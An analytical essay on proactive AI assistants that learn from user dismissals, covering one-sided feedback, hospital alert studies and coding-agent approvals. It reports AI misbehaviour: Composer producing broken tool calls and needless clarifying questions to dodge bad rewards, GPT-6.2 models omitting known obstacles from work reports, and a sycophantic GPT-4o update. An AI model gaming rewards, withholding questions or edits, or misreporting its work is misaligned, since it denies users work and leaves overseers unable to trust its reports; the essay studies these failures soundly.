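Learning is harder, but can still work, when feedback is one-sided, meaning that the learner gets it only on items it accepts. Suppose some rule classifies every item correctly and the learner has to find it. With full feedback, either a good learner makes a limited number of mistakes, however long it continues, or the task is too hard to learn at all. With one-sided feedback, there are also tasks in between, where the number of mistakes keeps growing, but only with the square root of the number of decisions. Ignoring constant factors, that means about 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in a million, so the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

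To do this well, the learner has to keep tasting some apples it expects to be bad. Nearly all the early methods chose those apples at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proved that a learner can do without randomness for any set of rules it could master with full feedback in the easiest version of the problem. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose which item to judge next, though it still gets no feedback when it predicts "no". These results cover learners designed for one-sided feedback, so they offer no guarantee for an assistant that shows only what it expects the user to accept.

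The same problem turns up in practical systems. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes a system that learns from an expert but tries to save the expert's time by using a less reliable rule where it can. A classifier predicts whether the expert and the rule would disagree. The system asks the expert when it predicts disagreement, and so learns whether the prediction was right, but when it predicts agreement, "it never finds out if it was wrong". The researchers counted mistakes separately for each action because some actions were much more common than others. An assistant has a similar reason to keep separate counts, since a good record on thousands of meeting reminders is poor evidence that it handles backup warnings well.

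### Ten showings

Suppose a user would accept 30% of a certain kind of message in the long run. The display threshold is 25%, so the assistant should keep showing it. The assistant tries the message ten times, calculates the share accepted, and stops if that share is below 25%. It will therefore stop if the user accepts none, one or two of the ten. The probability of that is

0.7<sup>10</sup> + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7<sup>9</sup> + 45 × 0.3<sup>2</sup> × 0.7<sup>8</sup> ≈ 3% + 12% + 23% = 38%.

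In more than a third of cases, then, bad luck alone makes the assistant drop a message it should have kept. Showing the message more times would probably have corrected the estimate, but the assistant won't show it again.

The assistant should stop showing a message that the user would accept only 20% of the time. The chance that the user accepts three or more of the first ten is 32%, almost as high, and the assistant would then wrongly continue. But this mistake corrects itself, because the dismissals accumulate as the assistant keeps showing the message.

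| | User would accept 30% | User would accept 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | Keep showing | Stop |
| Chance of the wrong decision after ten showings | 38% | 32% |
| Evidence after the wrong decision | None | More dismissals |
| How long the mistake lasts | Indefinitely | Until the average falls below 25% |

Checking more often makes the problem worse. If the assistant recalculates the average after every later showing and stops for good the first time it drops below 25%, it has about a 68% chance of eventually silencing the 30% message, because the average fluctuates. Waiting longer before the first decision helps, because the chance of a wrong stop after 100 showings is only about 11%. But then a user who doesn't want the message has to dismiss it dozens of times.

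The assistant's log would also make its mistakes look like good decisions. Suppose 1,000 people use the assistant, and each has a 30% chance of accepting any one of these messages. After ten showings each, the assistant stops for about 383 people and continues for 617. The 383 accepted an average of 15% of the messages they saw, and the 617 accepted 39%. Anyone reading the log would probably conclude that the assistant had found the people who didn't want the message, even though all 1,000 were equally likely to accept it.

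For ordinary suggestions, the harm is limited. A message that people accept 30% of the time is only just worth showing at this threshold, so losing it matters little. If people accept a message 60% of the time, the chance that they accept it two or fewer times in ten is about 1%, so an assistant that judges by acceptance will rarely silence a message that people clearly like.

The exception is a warning about a rare but severe danger. In the earlier example, 1% of backup warnings were correct, so even if the user accepts every correct one, there is a 90% chance that none of the first ten is correct. An assistant that then estimated the acceptance rate at 0% would stop warning the user, even with its threshold correctly set at 0.1%.

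Most real assistants use a model that generalises across kinds of message, rather than keeping a separate average for each. If a user accepts a calendar reminder, the model may raise its estimate for a deadline warning too. Generalising can bring back a silenced message, but it can also silence one the assistant has never tried, because the user dismissed others that seemed similar.

People's needs change. Someone with a salaried job may dismiss every reminder about quarterly tax payments, and be right to. If they later become self-employed, they will need those reminders, but an assistant that has stopped sending them can't learn this from dismissals.

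### A record with the silences missing

Machine learning researchers call a closely related difficulty the selective labels problem. It arises when earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. For example, a bank finds out whether people repay a loan only if it lends to them, so it can't use its own records to check whether it has been turning away good customers.

Missing outcomes affect what the assistant does next and also make it hard to check what it has already done. Suppose an assistant considers 1,000 messages, shows 100 and withholds 900, and the user accepts 40 of the 100. Based on the log, the share of the 1,000 messages that were acceptable could be anywhere from 4%, if the user would have rejected everything withheld, to 94%, if the user would have accepted all of it.

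The 40% rate among the messages shown may not hold for the 900 withheld, because the assistant chose to withhold messages that looked different. The developers also can't rely on the assistant's own predictions for those 900, because the predictions are what they are trying to check.

Testing a new model on the old log doesn't solve this. The Copilot filter described earlier is an example, since its developers tested it on suggestions that programmers had seen. Copilot already had its own filter in 2022. If that filter was still running when the researchers collected their data, any useful suggestions it hid were missing from both the training data and the test.

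LookOut and Coco tracked what users did without prompting, which gave them some evidence about whether they had been right to stay quiet. But a user who doesn't know that a backup has failed won't do anything unusual, so their behavior won't show that the assistant should have spoken up.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

In the ten-showings example, the assistant goes quiet by accident. Training can also make a model more likely to avoid difficult tasks, if avoiding them scores better than trying. Cursor found two such cases in Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Composer isn't a proactive assistant, because programmers ask for its help, but Cursor trains it on users' reactions, using a method it first tried on Cursor Tab.

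*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same cycle of release, feedback and adjustment. Each round takes about five hours, uses billions of tokens from Composer's interactions with users, and includes tests that check that the new version isn't significantly worse. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the method increased how often the model's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

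These improvements are modest, but they suggest that the rewards mostly encouraged the right behavior. The trouble came from reward hacking, in which a model gets better scores without doing what its designers wanted.

Cursor's model Composer acts through tool calls, which are instructions to do things like read a file or run a command. A call fails if it isn't in the required format, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call from the training data. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring it a negative reward.

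Discarding an example doesn't directly reward the behaviour in it, so the effect was probably indirect. Suppose a successful attempt scores 1 and a failed attempt scores −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.6 on average. Training makes such attempts less common, and some other response has to become more common in their place. Broken calls were a response that training never discouraged. (The scores are invented, and Cursor's actual rewards are more complicated.)

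Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1 in the invented scheme, an honest attempt that scores −0.6 becomes the better choice. The fix was simple because users almost never want a broken call.

The other case was harder to repair. Cursor based part of the reward on the edits that Composer made. Because a question couldn't earn a bad score the way an edit could, Composer started asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky.

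Asking a clarifying question is often good behaviour. If a programmer asks Composer to "clean up the login code", it may be better to ask what they mean than to rewrite 20 files. But Jackson and colleagues found that, because of a quirk in the reward function, "the incentive never reverses". However many questions Composer had asked, asking another never became a worse choice than making a risky edit. They report that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without a correction. They noticed the decline because they were monitoring that rate, and they changed the reward function to stabilise it, though they don't give the new formula.

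Suppose a coding assistant scores 1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad edit and 0 for asking a question. An edit then has a positive average score only if its chance of success is above 50%. At 40%, it scores −0.2 on average, so the assistant does better by asking. But if the request was clear, the question wasted the programmer's time and should score below zero. If needless questions score −0.4, the assistant does better by editing whenever the chance of success is above 30%. It is difficult to penalise only the needless questions, but penalising every question would teach the assistant to guess when a request is ambiguous.

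An assistant that gets a reward of zero for staying silent has the same weakness. Zero is reasonable in the simplified rewards for Cursor Tab, because a programmer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing. It is far too high for an assistant that should have warned someone about a wrong dose and didn't. To lower it, the designers would need to know that the warning was warranted, and they can't learn that from a log of dismissals.

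Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unnoticed when a model learns from real users. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users complain when the model doesn't do their work, so each attempted hack in effect produces a bug report. This is a good argument for Composer, because programmers who ask for an edit notice when they don't get one. But users of a proactive assistant haven't asked for a warning, so they have no reason to notice when one is missing, and they might well see the quieter assistant as an improvement.

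Developers could monitor the number of warnings, much as Cursor monitored edits, and investigate any sudden drop. But the count alone wouldn't show whether the drop was bad. Cursor Tab made 21% fewer suggestions after its training, and Cursor counted that as a success.

Cursor expects Composer to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Users would then react less often, but to finished work. That could help with omissions, because a user who finds that the program deletes customer records may give a bad score to a model that didn't mention the risk. But if the program doesn't delete any until months later, the model will already have received a good score.

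### Obstacles left out of reports

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

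Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, repeats OpenAI's summary that the models were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The word "known" means that the models had detected the obstacles they left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, has a section titled "Blocker Deception". A report that leaves out an obstacle can mislead the user whether or not the model has any intention to deceive.

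There is no evidence that dismissals caused these omissions. Training might have favoured reports that sounded successful, or OpenAI's effort to make the models use fewer tokens might have led them to leave things out, but there is no evidence for these explanations either. The finding does show that a new model can become less likely to volunteer bad news while scoring about the same as its predecessor on most other tests. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

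Omissions like these would be difficult to find in users' feedback. Suppose someone asks an agent to add up a year's sales from 12 monthly files. One file is missing, and the agent reports a total for the other 11 without mentioning it. The user sees a plausible number and thanks the agent. A system that learned from the user's thanks would count the omission as a success, but a tester who had removed the file beforehand would recognize it as a failure.

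### What users take silence to mean

A missing warning does more harm if the user treats silence as a sign that all is well. Suppose an assistant warns someone every week that their backup is failing. They dismiss the warning each time, intending to deal with it later, and after two months the warnings stop. They could easily conclude that the backup is working again, when the assistant has stopped warning them because they kept dismissing the warnings.

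Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish between compliance and reliance. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler test whether the two are independent. They define compliance as the tendency to act on an alert, and reliance as the tendency to do nothing as long as there is no alert. Overriding an alert is a failure of compliance. A person who forgets about their backup once the warnings stop is relying on the assistant.

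In theory, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value of the alerts, and reliance on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences for which there is no danger. In the earlier example of 100,000 drug orders, 94,915 set off no alert, and 10 of those were dangerous, or about 1 in 9,500. If the software learned to withhold every alert, the 90 dangerous orders it used to catch would also go through without one, and 1 silent order in 1,000 would be dangerous. An order without an alert would then be more than nine times as likely to be dangerous as before, but the doctor would see no difference on the screen.

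*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested how people respond to the two kinds of error. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge's value left a safe range. After 20 practice trials, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds. The gauge left its safe range in half of them.

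One group had no help with the gauge. The other three had an automated aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. The second group's aid was always right. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and the fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 48 of 80 trials, or 60%. Dixon and colleagues told the students which kind of error to expect.

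| Aid | Time to respond to a true alarm | Error in the joystick task, before any alarm or failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds | About 100–130 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 243 |
| Many misses | 0.37 seconds | 182 |

Students without an aid took 0.91 seconds to notice the same failures, so an aid with many false alarms left people slower than no aid. Their joystick error was also between 100 and 130.

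Students with the miss-prone aid trusted its alarms completely and responded as fast as those with the perfect aid. Because they did not trust its silence, they watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures it missed, but this left less attention for the joystick. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms were more damaging overall than misses, and a designer could reasonably cite this in favour of quieter assistants.

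However, the experiment's conditions made misses easier for the students to handle. They knew in advance that the aid would miss failures, and after each trial the screen showed whether their own response had been right. Failures were also common, which gave them a good reason to keep watching the gauge. The experiment shows that people can stop relying on silence when they know it is unreliable. A user whose assistant gradually learns to withhold warnings gets no notice of the change and no such feedback on their own responses.

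The false alarms also had an effect that the simple theory doesn't predict. The false-alarm-prone aid missed nothing, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alarm. Yet their joystick error was high even in quiet periods, which suggests that they were checking the gauge anyway. Earlier experiments with simulated drone flights had suggested the same thing, but less conclusively.

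One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that people notice false alarms immediately but may never notice a miss. A false alarm could therefore damage trust in the whole system, including trust that its silence means nothing is wrong. The frequent alarms may also have distracted the students, or the students may have looked at the gauge early to judge the next alarm faster.

If false alarms do make people check for themselves, removing them should make people check less and rely more on the assistant's silence. That is fine if the assistant removed only useless messages. If it also removed some warranted warnings, people would check less when they needed to check more. No experiment here has tested this with an assistant that learns from dismissals, but Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, call over-reliance a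 recognised source of bad outcomes in computerised decision support.

In the worst case, a person could be worse off with a quiet assistant than with none. Suppose someone faces 100 serious deadline problems over several years and would spot 80 of them alone. With an assistant that warns them of 90, they act on every warning but check their calendar less, so they spot only 30% of the rest. If the assistant then learns to warn them of only 30 in 100, and they still check as little as before, they catch 51, which is fewer than they would have spotted alone.

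| | Caught through a warning | Caught by the person alone | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No assistant | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Assistant warns of 90 problems | 90 | 3 | 7 |
| Assistant warns of 30 problems | 30 | 21 | 49 |

These figures are invented. A person who missed several deadlines would probably start checking again, but if a backup were failing, they might not find out until they had lost their files.

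## How far does hospital evidence apply to AI assistants?

Most of the evidence that people wrongly dismiss warnings comes from hospitals, and developers of AI assistants have good reasons to doubt that it applies to their products. A drug alert is about what a medicine will do to a patient, and the prescriber can be mistaken about that. But the usefulness of a suggested article depends mostly on what the user wants. Someone who dismisses an article about tomato varieties because tomatoes bore them can hardly be wrong, so the dismissal measures the suggestion's usefulness almost directly.

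Mistakes also do less harm. If an assistant wrongly stops suggesting a certain kind of code, a programmer has to type a little more. Assistants get more feedback, and it is more personal, because one person may react to an assistant dozens of times a day, while a hospital often applies the same alert rules to all its staff. Unlike most hospital software, an assistant can respond to a dismissal by changing the wording, waiting for a better moment or asking the user what was wrong.

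This is a convincing case for learning from dismissals of everyday suggestions. It is weaker for warnings, because their value depends on facts the user may not know.

### Offers at the wrong moment

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day study of 15 professional developers who did their normal work with a proactive assistant in Fleet, a JetBrains code editor. The assistant made 229 offers to improve the quality of their code, and the developers could open, dismiss or ignore each one.

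Developers' responses depended on when the offer appeared. After a commit, which records a finished piece of work, they opened 52% of 155 offers. After giving the editor's AI an unclear instruction, they opened 46% of 35. But after declining an edit from the AI, they opened only 31% of 39 offers and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement". An assistant that pooled all 229 offers would get an open rate of about 48% and miss these differences.

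Each offer was a small notice that developers had to open to see the suggestions, so the dismissals could not have been judgements of the suggestions. In earlier sessions with seven developers, the researchers also found that people often rejected a suggestion because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved of it. Mozannar and colleagues' study of Copilot likewise found that rejections depended heavily on what programmers were doing at the time.

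However, timing can't explain the whole difference, because the offers themselves differed. The assistant offered to review finished work after a commit, but after a declined edit it offered more help to someone who had just turned some down. Only 39 offers followed a declined edit, so a few irritated developers could also account for much of the result.

Opening an offer didn't mean the developer approved of it, either. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. An assistant that counted every opened offer as a success would often have done so before the developer had read anything.

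Engagement stayed fairly steady over the five days, but the number of active users fell from 18 to 8, so the average could hide a decline like the one in the hospital studies. In an invented example, 8 users open 60% of offers at first and the other 10 open 40%, for an average of 49%. If those 10 leave, the remaining 8 could drop from 60% to 49% without changing the average. Still, eight people chose to keep using the assistant after the study's required five days, so some of them probably found it useful.

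Li, Maram and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Not Now*, found stronger objections to an assistant that interrupted people often. Their assistant, PEARL, helped players of a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. By default, it sent a message every time a player connected two parts of the board, with no minimum gap between messages. At least five of the ten players minimised or abandoned it. One complained that it "was telling me the answer before I asked it".

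Players who objected to the interruptions rarely objected to the content, and several liked PEARL's explanations when they asked for them. A system that treated a minimised window as a rejection of the explanation would have learned the wrong thing. It would have made the same mistake with the doctors who complained that a blood pressure alert appeared before they met the patient.

PEARL's content also had problems. Three players found its responses generic or repetitive. Another read advice about a piece they had already removed from the board. That advice might have been correct a few seconds earlier, so bad timing can make a message wrong as well as annoying.

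These studies support the argument that assistants can improve by changing when they offer help. JetBrains, for example, could keep the offers after commits and drop those after declined edits.

### A tutor that mostly waited

An assistant can also interrupt much less from the start. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, Kotalwar, Borchers and colleagues (2026) built a tutor that used a phone camera to watch people solve calculus problems on paper. They randomly assigned 117 adults to one of three versions. The first answered typed or dictated questions without seeing the written work, the second could also look at the work when answering, and the third could start a conversation itself.

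The proactive version of the tutor analysed the learner's work at regular intervals, using a correct solution. It waited by default, but could interrupt to point out a clear and consequential error or to help someone who had been stuck on the same step for some time. A pause alone did not count as being stuck, and the tutor stayed quiet for a while after every message.

The tutor analyzed the work of 40 learners 5,047 times and waited after 96% of those analyses. It delivered 167 messages, 157 of which pointed out an error. Learners received an average of about four messages each in a 35-minute session, and eight received none.

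Those who received messages rated them an average of 5.5 out of 7 for supporting their progress and 2.5 out of 7 for interrupting their work. Twelve people in the group, 11 of whom had received messages, wanted the tutor to take more initiative. One learner valued the corrections because they hadn't realised they had made a mistake. Another wanted the tutor to point out mistakes without being asked, but not the next step.

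This is good evidence that people can welcome an assistant that speaks rarely and usually for a good reason. But Kotalwar and colleagues wrote rules for when the tutor should speak, rather than having it learn from dismissals, and they gave it the answers. An assistant checking a contract or a backup won't usually have a correct solution to consult. Errors in calculus exercises are also much more common than severe drug reactions, which makes it easier for the tutor to avoid false alarms.

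We can't tell from the ratings how many errors the tutor let pass. The study also did not establish that the messages helped people learn. Test scores rose in all three groups with no detectable difference between them, although the study could not have detected a difference smaller than about 0.9 points on the nine-point test.

### Learning from refusals and wrong answers

A quiz experiment shows that refusals can be useful feedback when a system also learns whether the person needed help. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) gave 32 people general-knowledge questions while sensors recorded their mouse movements and skin conductance, which changes with stress and effort. The system used these signals to estimate how much a person was struggling, and offered an explanation from a language model if the estimate was above a threshold.

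After each question, the system adjusted the threshold by these amounts:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Offered no help | +1 | −4 |
| Offered help, person accepted | −1 | −2 |
| Offered help, person refused | +4 | +2 |

A positive number raised the threshold, so the system offered help less often. An assistant that relies on dismissals has no equivalent of the top right cell, which covers cases where the system stayed silent and the person got the question wrong. In those cases, the system made its largest adjustment towards offering more help.

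The researchers compared this rule with a reversed version, which raised the threshold whenever the original would have lowered it, and with random adjustments.

| | Original rule | Reversed rule | Random adjustments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 62% | 51% | 55% |
| Offers accepted | 68% | 39% | 44% |
| Missed needs, as a share of questions where people said they needed help | 21% | 44% | 43% |

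The original rule clearly beat two bad ones, but the experiment didn't compare it with a fixed threshold, which a developer would probably use otherwise. The original rule also led to more offers of help, about 14 per block of 20 questions, compared with 11 or 12 under the other two rules. That difference was not statistically significant, but it could explain some of the improvement.

In the bottom right cell, where someone refused help and then answered wrongly, the system became less likely to offer help again. This may be reasonable in a quiz, where people are entitled to make their own mistakes. If a doctor refused a warning and then ordered the wrong dose, the same adjustment would make the next warning less likely.

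And a quiz reveals the right answer immediately, which deadlines and backups usually don't.

### Praise, complaints and explanations

Chatbots get so much feedback that one might expect the mistakes in it to cancel out. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two large public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat, for messages in which users praised, corrected or complained about the previous answer. In 109 conversations they labelled by hand, feedback made up more than half of users' messages in the later turns, and most of it was negative.

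Praise was an unreliable sign of a good answer. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users had praised a chatbot for helping with something it should have refused. A system that rewarded every praised answer would also learn to help with such requests.

Simply rewarding praised answers and discouraging criticised ones gave mixed results. With feedback from LMSYS, a small model called Vicuna scored no higher than before on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test conversations. Its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, a set of longer and harder questions. Another model, Mistral, improved on MT-Bench.

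Liu, Zhang and Choi also asked a stronger model to rewrite criticised answers using the users' complaints, and trained Vicuna on the results. With complaints from WildChat, Vicuna scored 6.9 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.4 when the stronger model had written new answers without seeing the complaints. But it scored lower on WildBench, at 23.4 compared with 28.0. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess what dissatisfied users wanted may become worse at following clear instructions.

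Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be much use. They added errors to good answers and asked two models to improve the results, giving the models different amounts of feedback.

| Feedback given to the model | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
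|---|---:|---:|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A full explanation helped about three times as much as a bare statement that something was wrong. This supports the argument that assistants should ask users why they dismissed a message. An unexplained dismissal means at most that something is wrong. Something was always wrong in this experiment, but when a developer dismisses an offer because they are busy, there may be nothing to fix.

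The explanations in the experiment were correct by design, unlike the reasons clinicians pick from a menu to get past an alert. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested real complaints, and the larger model resolved 89% of them when it could see the complaint and 70% when it couldn't. But they counted a complaint as resolved if the new answer did what the user asked, so a model that couldn't see the complaint was bound to do worse. A human annotator's judgements also agreed only weakly with the automatic ones on these cases.

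When only the answer written with feedback had resolved a real complaint, an AI judge preferred that answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Developers who rely on such judges to check whether feedback helps could therefore discard feedback that works.

Some correct complaints apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' software classified 48% of real complaints as relevant to everyone who asked the same question. The rest were more like the complaint of a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Even one person's preferences can depend on the situation. In the memory test described earlier, 18 of the 56 preferences that Li and colleagues gave their simulated users differed between work and personal life.

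### The agreeable version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing its release.

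The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from becoming too agreeable. OpenAI did not measure how much the ratings contributed.

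Before OpenAI released the new model, some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to its other evaluations, which looked good, and to a test with a small group of users, who seemed to like the model. The user test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that those ratings may have encouraged.

Dismissals are a form of short-term feedback. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

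The episode is only indirect evidence about proactive assistants, because ChatGPT was answering people who had written to it. But it shows that a lot of feedback does not protect against a bias that many users share.

### Approving requests without reading them

Coding agents provide the closest parallel to hospital overrides. An agent may ask for permission before it runs a command, changes a file or uses an outside service. Like a drug alert, the request gives the developer a chance to stop something harmful. A developer who clicks "approve" without reading the request is like a doctor who clicks "override" without reading the alert, because both let the action go ahead unchecked.

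*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. These developers were careful with code, but reviewing the finished code won't necessarily reveal that an agent deleted data or read a password file along the way.

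Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. They may have used agents more, and so had more chances to hear about problems and to get tired of approval requests. We can't tell from the survey whether habituation, overload or a reasonable belief that most requests are harmless led to these approvals.

Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative, such as one showing a short, routine-looking command that would run a script that could do almost anything. All 290 reports concern things that went wrong, so they can't show how often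 automatic approval leads to harm.

People can read each request less carefully without paying less attention overall. Wu and colleagues cite data from millions of sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have learned to watch for signs of trouble, as nurses learn which bedside alarms need a quick response.

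A system that learned only from approvals would miss this and might conclude that a user trusts the agent to delete files, when the user has stopped reading the requests or is relying on being able to step in. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise developers of these systems not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because approvals may reflect fatigue.

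Salerno and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a refusal. A user who stops an agent from deleting one folder may object only to that deletion, or may want a solution that deletes nothing. If the system wrongly assumes the broader objection, it will avoid actions that the user would have allowed.

Asking people to set rules in advance may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked fewer actions that went too far than case-by-case approval did. Yet a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

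### What transfers from hospitals

The table compares the main hospital findings with the evidence from AI assistants. None of these studies spent months tracking how people responded to an assistant's warnings about serious dangers, so the findings that matter most for safety are the least tested.

| Hospital finding | Evidence from AI assistants | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| A dismissal may be about timing, not content | Developers and game players rejected help that came at a bad moment | Yes |
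| People click past frequent prompts without checking them | Many developers approve some agent actions without close review | Yes, for permission requests |
| When a danger is rare, most warnings are false alarms | The arithmetic is the same, but errors in tasks such as calculus exercises are common | In part |
| The reasons people give for dismissals are often unreliable | Correct explanations help chatbots much more than bare complaints, but real complaints can be personal or mistaken | In part |
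| Responses can decline over months | Engagement held steady for five days, but more than half the users left | Untested |
| People dismiss many warranted warnings about serious harm | The quiz study recorded wrong answers after refusals, but nothing serious was at stake | Untested |
| Switching off frequently dismissed warnings can hide real dangers | The studies of restraint and timing did not measure this | Untested |

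## How can an assistant reduce interruptions without hiding dangers?

An assistant that treats all its messages alike must either interrupt people too often or drop warnings they need. One alternative, which hospitals call tiering, is to sort warnings by how much harm they could prevent and interrupt people only for the most serious.

### Tiers by severity

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one displayed alerts differently depending on their severity. The two hospitals produced 71,350 alerts over a year.

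| Alerts accepted | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

Doctors at the tiered hospital accepted 100% of severe alerts because those alerts were hard stops, which kept them from continuing with the order even if they disagreed. The second row is more informative because doctors at both hospitals could dismiss moderately severe alerts, and those at the tiered hospital accepted nearly three times as many. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide on the same data, suggests that they were less fatigued because fewer alerts interrupted them. But with only two hospitals, any other difference between them could explain the result. Doctors at the untiered hospital also accepted severe alerts much more often than moderate ones, so they could partly tell them apart without tiers.

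A severity label may achieve little by itself. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts these results with a study of outpatient prescribing, probably the three-state study described earlier, in which severity made little difference to which alerts clinicians accepted.

Hospitals also have no standard to copy. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many levels to use or what to call them. Companies that sell lists of drug interactions have to rate each one for a generic patient because they can't see the real patient's record.

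### AI Consult in Nairobi

A language model can read a patient's record and rate the danger for that patient. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that does this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In the first version of the tool, the officers had to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version checks their notes automatically as they move from one part of the record to the next.

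Each check produces a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. The tick means there are no concerns. The clinician can open the bell or ignore it. They have to acknowledge the pop-up, but can then continue without changing anything.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, and physicians who didn't know which clinicians had it rated the notes from a sample of visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

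Those results come from the second part of the study. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where at least one part of the notes was still red at its final check. At the start, this share was 35–40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts, so the red pop-ups were making little difference.

Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached clinicians, and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits left in red, meaning with a serious alert unresolved, fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

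A clinician can clear a red alert by changing the treatment or by writing a fuller note. By the end of the study, typical notes were about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The physicians who judged the care relied on these notes, so part of the fall in errors may reflect better notes rather than better care.

Korom and colleagues also compared the final colour with the physicians' verdicts, which tests whether the tiers mean anything:

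| Share of visits with an error | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about the choice of tests. Physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick for treatment, although some of these may not have been real errors, since two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed. Penda had added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see if an alert was coming, but a reassuring signal like this could also encourage them to stop checking their own work.

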